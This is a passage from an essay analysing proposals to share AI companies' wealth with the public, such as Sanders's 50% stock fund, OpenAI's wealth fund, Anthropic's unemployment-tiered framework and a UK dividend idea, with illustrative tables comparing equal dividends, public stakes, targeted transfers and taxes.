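President Donald Trump also raised public ownership in June, telling reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would make the public a partner in the industry. The White House did not say how large the stakes would be or what it would do with them. His commerce secretary reportedly favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while his treasury secretary preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children. The government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans shares in AI companies.

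In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described reported talks about a much smaller stake. If Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta also gave 5 percent, the government would hold about $800 billion in shares, according to The Fulcrum. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $120.

OpenAI had already suggested a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it called "intentionally early and exploratory". Gardels quotes the main passage in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would invest both in companies that make AI and in companies that use it, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the money would come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has separately proposed an annual tax on companies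 above a certain value, set at 2.5 percent of their market value and paid in shares. A fund that kept all these shares would own half of each company after about 27 years.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would wait to see what happens to jobs before introducing the largest measures. *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or higher taxes on capital gains would fund it. Amodei also mentions investment accounts for everyone.

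His company's framework, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sets out responses to three levels of unemployment. At about 5 percent, it would expand existing investment accounts to more people and a wider range of assets. At 10 percent, the priority would be more generous unemployment insurance. It would use basic income, wealth funds and shared equity only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

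This order suits people whose claim is based on losing work. It does less for the Workers in Unshared AI, who keep their jobs and stay at 15 while the Owners rise to 100. Anthropic says that governments should also watch wages and labour's share of income, and labour's share would fall in this case.

In *A Piece of the Machine*, Byrne (2026), a British member of Parliament, proposes a National AI Dividend Fund. He wants the public to receive part of the profit when public money, infrastructure or data helps to create it. One of his examples is electricity. Microsoft and other companies face waits until 2033 for some grid connections, so an earlier connection is worth a great deal to them. Byrne also hopes a dividend would make people more willing to use AI at work, which he thinks Britain's productivity depends on. He cites a poll in which only 7 percent of the British public expected the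 benefits to be shared fairly.

Americans seem open to a public stake in AI companies. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19 about legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Of the 849 randomly assigned to read that "a Senator" had proposed the legislation, 69 percent supported it. Of the 841 who read that Sanders had, 64 percent did, a difference that chance could explain. Republican support was 59 percent without his name and 48 percent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

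Verasight did not mention the $1,000 or any effect on investment and pensions in its question. It also did not ask people for their reasons, so we can't tell how many wanted a share for themselves and how many objected to the owners having so much.

These plans were all still proposals in October, when *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) criticised the idea of an AI wealth fund. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at the time.

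### Why the source of the money matters

Paying everyone the same amount does not change the dollar gap between their incomes. If one person earns $20,000 and another earns $1 million, giving each of them $1,000 still leaves them $980,000 apart.

The tax that pays for it can narrow the gap. Suppose a government takes a fraction *t* of everyone's income and divides the proceeds equally. The two people end up with (1 − *t*)*x* + *T* and (1 − *t*)*y* + *T*, so the gap between them shrinks to (1 − *t*)(*x* − *y*). A 10 percent tax makes every gap 10 percent smaller. A tax that only the rich pay narrows the gaps between them and everyone else, but not the gaps among everyone else.

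The next table starts from Unshared AI. In the second row, each person receives 5 units from outside the society. In the third, the Owners pay 15 units and everyone, including the Owners, receives 5. In the last, the same 15 units go to whoever is worst off, which first lifts the Poor to the Workers' level and then raises both groups equally.

| Policy | Owners | Workers | Poor | Complaints against the best-off |
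|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unshared AI | 100 | 15 | 10 | 175 |
| Equal payment from outside | 105 | 20 | 15 | 175 |
| Equal dividend paid for by the Owners | 90 | 20 | 15 | 145 |
| Transfers to the worst-off | 85 | 20 | 20 | 130 |

The first equal payment benefits everyone but does not reduce complaints measured by absolute gaps. The second payment reduces these complaints by 30 because the Owners pay 15 and get back only 5.

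Sanders's bill would likewise narrow wealth gaps through its tax on shares, not its $1,000 payments. A founder with $100 billion in AI shares would keep about $50 billion. The effect on complaints could still be small if we measure them by well-being, since a person may live as well on $50 billion as on $100 billion.

Growiec and colleagues conclude that a basic income does not by itself change inequality, so its effect depends on how the government pays for it. This is true of absolute gaps. But their formula divides each person's income by the average, and by that relative measure an equal payment to everyone from outside reduces inequality, because it raises the average without changing the gaps. In the table, such a payment moves the Owners from 10 times the level of the Poor to 7 times.

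### Which policies would keep working

Growiec and colleagues compare the main policies in a single model. Production requires both physical capital (including computers and robots) and instructions for using it, which people or AI software can supply. Each is of little use without enough of the other, so most of the income eventually goes to whichever is scarcer.

Workers keep a substantial share of income only while some essential tasks still need a person. After that, the owners of hardware receive nearly all of it. AI software is too easy to copy to stay scarce, so its share falls towards zero whether or not people are still needed, although it may rise steeply at first.

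The model therefore gives little long-run support to a *token tax*, a tax on AI use (a token is a small unit of text that an AI model processes). If software earns 20 percent of national income and a government takes half of that, it can pay out 10 percent of national income. If software's share falls to 1 percent, the same tax pays out only half a percent. Growiec and colleagues think a token tax could reduce inequality more than a general capital tax in the short run, but that its effect would soon disappear.

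*Universal basic capital* gives each person a right to part of the income from capital, for example through equal holdings in a public fund. The table shows how this and the other policies perform in the model. In every row except the first, the government pays out the revenue equally as a basic income.

| Policy | Who owns capital | Lasting effect on income inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Ownership becomes more equal | Lower |
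| Tax on capital, computing power or robots | No change | Lower |
| Sale of permits to build computing power or robots | No change | Lower |
| Tax on land or energy | No change | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | No change | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on AI use | No change | None |

These conclusions apply whether people still do some essential work or AI does all of it. The authors expect the most lasting reductions from universal basic capital and from a basic income that the government funds with capital taxes and raises in line with capital income. A payment fixed at $1,000 would become almost irrelevant if the economy grew tenfold.

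A capital tax and universal basic capital can produce the same incomes. If the public receives half of all capital income and divides it equally, every gap in capital income halves, whether the money comes from taxation or ownership. Growiec and colleagues suspect the tax would be harder to sustain. Owners who still held all the capital could hide it, move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. With public ownership, payments would rise automatically with capital income. But ownership could become concentrated again unless people were prevented from selling their holdings or building up more than their share.

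Permits are harder to evade than an annual tax because a company must buy them before building. Land cannot move abroad, but natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, so taxing them may raise too little. A consumption tax interferes less with investment, and Growiec and colleagues cite work suggesting that it could achieve much of the redistribution while labour's share of income was falling. It would redistribute less once AI used a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption.

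The results depend on the assumptions that people keep control of AI and what it produces, that each kind of income goes roughly to whoever owns what produced it, and that capital keeps accumulating. They also depend on the assumption that, without new policies, ownership of capital and AI stays about as concentrated as it is now. Growiec and colleagues do not model prices in detail. If a few companies had enough market power to keep charging high prices for AI software, its share of income might not vanish, and a token tax could remain useful.

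On the model's assumptions, a fund should own hardware and not only shares in AI developers. The fund in Sanders's bill would own hardware, because the bill covers data centres, computing infrastructure and robotics. OpenAI's fund would own a broader mix of companies. Byrne's idea of sharing in the profits from data centres also fits the model, and it matters especially for a country like Britain if foreign companies own much of the hardware. Growiec and colleagues point out that when capital income flows abroad, inequality among the country's own people may fall, but only because the country is poorer. People's complaints against one another would then weaken even though nobody in the country had gained.

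### An equal dividend, a public stake or help for the poorest

An equal dividend is simple, and nobody has to prove she is poor enough to receive it. It meets part of the Workers' and the Poor's claims against Unshared AI. It also fits the view that everyone is owed an equal share because everyone bears the risks of AI or jointly owns public research.

But the equal dividend sends money back to the Owners. Replacing it with transfers to the worst-off would lower each Owner from 90 to 85, raise each Poor person from 15 to 20, and leave the Workers at 20. By Adler's argument, this is more just. It would also lower complaints against the best-off from 145 to 130 and remove the Poor's complaint against the Workers.

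Targeting may waste some of the gain, because officials must check incomes, some poor people do not apply, and people who lose benefits as they earn more have less reason to work. How much waste is acceptable depends on the priority we give to the worse-off. If we score well-being by its square root, targeting beats the equal dividend as long as a little over 2 of the 5 units taken from each Owner reach a Poor person.

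A public stake can start out paying the same as an equal dividend, but the two differ if the gains from AI turn out to be larger or smaller than expected. In Unshared AI, each Owner gains 80, and a stake of 18.75 percent in that gain pays out 15, or 5 per person. The next table shows what happens if the gain doubles or halves, assuming for simplicity that profits and well-being rise and fall together.

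| Gain from AI | Policy | Owners | Workers | Poor | Complaints against the best-off |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 160 | Fixed dividend | 170 | 20 | 15 | 305 |
| 160 | Public stake | 160 | 25 | 20 | 275 |
| 40 | Fixed dividend | 50 | 20 | 15 | 65 |
| 40 | Public stake | 55 | 17.5 | 12.5 | 80 |

The stake gives the public a share of the profits, as if they were partners, whereas a fixed dividend treats them like creditors. The stake therefore suits people who say that their writing or taxes helped make AI valuable. It also works as insurance, a point Growiec and colleagues take from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. If AI replaces much human work, AI profits will probably be high, so the stake will pay most when people most need another income. If AI disappoints, the stake will pay little, but more people will still have their jobs.

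A stake with voting rights can also address the objection that the Owners have too much power. The other two designs don't change who controls AI.

How satisfactory each design looks depends on the baseline. The Poor do better under all three than in No AI. In Equal without AI, they are at 15. The equal dividend also leaves them at 15, transfers to the worst-off leave them at 20, and a stake would leave them at 12.5 if the gain halved. The best result for the worst-off is 25, in Heavily shared AI, which is 10 more than they have with the equal dividend and 5 more than with the transfers.

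None of the designs comes close to resolving complaints about inequality. Even transfers to the worst-off leave complaints at 130, compared with 15 in the No AI scenario.

### $1,000 for every American, or $425 for the world's poorest

Sanders defends his bill partly by arguing that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, but the payments would go only to Americans. We can ask what the same money would do in other countries, leaving aside for now whether the United States owes it to foreigners.

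Paying $1,000 a year to about 340 million Americans would cost $340 billion, slightly less than the fund's estimated first payout. Roughly 800 million people are in extreme poverty, which the World Bank now defines as living on less than $3 a day. Dividing $340 billion among them would give each about $425 a year.

Logarithmic weights measure a gain by the ratio of a person's new income to her old income. If her income rises from *a* to *b*, the gain counts as ln(*b*/*a*), where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling an income of $1,000 therefore counts as much as doubling an income of $100,000.

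The table uses one illustrative income for each group. The $1,095 is $3 a day for a year. The middle row shows what would happen if the money went to the poorest tenth of Americans instead.

| Who receives the $340 billion | Each person gets | Income before | Weighted gain per person | Total weighted gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All 340 million Americans | $1,000 | $40,000 | 0.025 | 8.4 million |
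| The poorest 34 million Americans | $10,000 | $15,000 | 0.511 | 17 million |
| 800 million people in extreme poverty | $425 | $1,095 | 0.328 | 262 million |

On this measure, the money does about 31 times as much good when it goes to the people in extreme poverty as when every American gets an equal payment. Giving it to the people in extreme poverty would still do more good if the assumed income of every American were only $10,000. The total in the first row would then be 32 million, about an eighth of the total in the last row.

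The comparison probably understates the difference. Most people in extreme poverty have less than $3 a day, a figure that allows for lower prices in poor countries, while the $425 does not. But the comparison also leaves out the cost of finding and paying 800 million people, some of whom live under governments that might take the money. About 97 percent of the money could be lost before the equal payment to Americans did as much good.

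The logarithm may describe how much well-being people get from money, in which case a utilitarian would also send the money abroad. Or it may express extra priority for people with low incomes. A prioritarian who accepted the first interpretation would add priority for people with low well-being, which would further strengthen the case for sending the money abroad.

The answer is the same when we compare individuals who receive equal amounts. A poor American gains 0.511 and a person in extreme poverty only 0.328 because fewer people share the money in the middle row. If the money went to only 34 million of the people in extreme poverty, they would also get $10,000 each, and each would gain 2.3.

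Someone who thinks a state owes economic equality only to its own citizens could still prefer the option in the middle row to the one in the first, because it does about twice as much good as paying every American.

### If share prices fall

AI shares could lose much of their value. Fortune (2026) contrasted a fund that would hold shares in loss-making companies with Alaska's Permanent Fund, which pays residents a dividend from oil revenue. Nobody can be sure what a stake in a company is worth before it lists its shares. Prospect adds that AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. For instance, Nvidia invested $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to spend it on Nvidia's chips. Such deals make it hard to tell how much of the boom reflects real demand.

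Sanders's office replies that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the dividend would still lose income. If the fund's value halved, a 5 percent payout would fall from just over $1,000 to a little over $500 per person. The bill would soften sudden changes by basing payments on average market value, but it would not let the fund sell AI shares to buy safer assets. OpenAI's more diversified fund would be better protected, though it would gain less if AI companies did far better than other companies.

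### When the regulator is also an owner

A government that owned half of an AI company would gain when the company's share price rose. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that it might then weaken regulations, suppress competition or encourage people to use AI where they should not. If Nvidia's value grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's stake would double, so the fund's managers would have the same reason as private investors to promote chip sales. The essay cites Norway's stakes in oil companies as a precedent. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would also have a reason never to let the companies fail.

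Sanders's bill contains some protections. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and environmental sustainability as well as financial solvency. No more than four could belong to one party, and the fund could not bail out AI companies. But Congress could still use other revenue to rescue them. And if every voter received a payment that depended on AI profits, Congress might be under more pressure to protect those profits.

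Taxes already give governments a financial stake in company profits. With a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the US government receives about 21 cents of each extra dollar of profit. If it also owned half the company, and so half of the after-tax profit, its share would rise to about 60 cents. Public ownership would therefore greatly increase an existing conflict of interest, but so would a tax that raised the same amount.

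Ownership differs from the other proposals because it can carry votes. A fund without votes could neither order a company to release an unsafe model nor stop it from doing so. Sanders wants the public to have voting power, which he thinks Altman's ideas would not provide. Critics worry that commissioners pursuing both safety and income may compromise on safety. One answer is to leave safety to a separate regulator that receives none of the money.

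### Whether companies would invest less

Analysts who spoke to The Center Square warned that the bill would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. To discourage such moves, the bill would continue to tax a company that relocates its headquarters if its managers stay in the United States or most of its shareholders remain the same. But it cannot stop people from founding new companies in other countries.

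For companies that are already large, the tax might discourage less investment than its size suggests, because it would fall on existing shares, and nobody can undo the investments behind them. Someone who bought new shares afterwards would expect to keep the whole return if she trusted Congress not to repeat the tax.

The tax could do more damage to new companies. Suppose investors are considering putting $10 million into a start-up and expect their shares to be worth $15 million when its sales reach $200 million. If the company then had to give up half its stock, their shares would be worth $7.5 million, so they would not invest. A company with sales of $199 million would also have a strong reason to stop growing or split in two. Rates that rise gradually, as in the Windfall Clause, would avoid this sudden jump.

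Amodei gives a more general reason to worry less about investment. He expects powerful AI to make growth so fast and robust that the main difficulty will be sharing the benefits, not encouraging people to produce them. If he is right, a society could accept a tax that slowed growth somewhat. But that economy does not exist yet, and a tax that takes effect in 90 days would affect the companies trying to build it. Cohen's question also applies when investors themselves give the warning, because they are partly predicting their own choices.

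Growiec and colleagues mention that basing each company's contribution to a public fund on its sales in the country would make moving abroad less attractive. A company that left would still owe the contribution as long as it sold to customers there.

Altman's annual tax would take about 22 percent of an investor's holding over ten years, while Sanders's bill would take half at once, so the tax would do less to discourage someone from founding a company. But people who invested in a large company later would also have to pay Altman's tax, which they would not under Sanders's bill.
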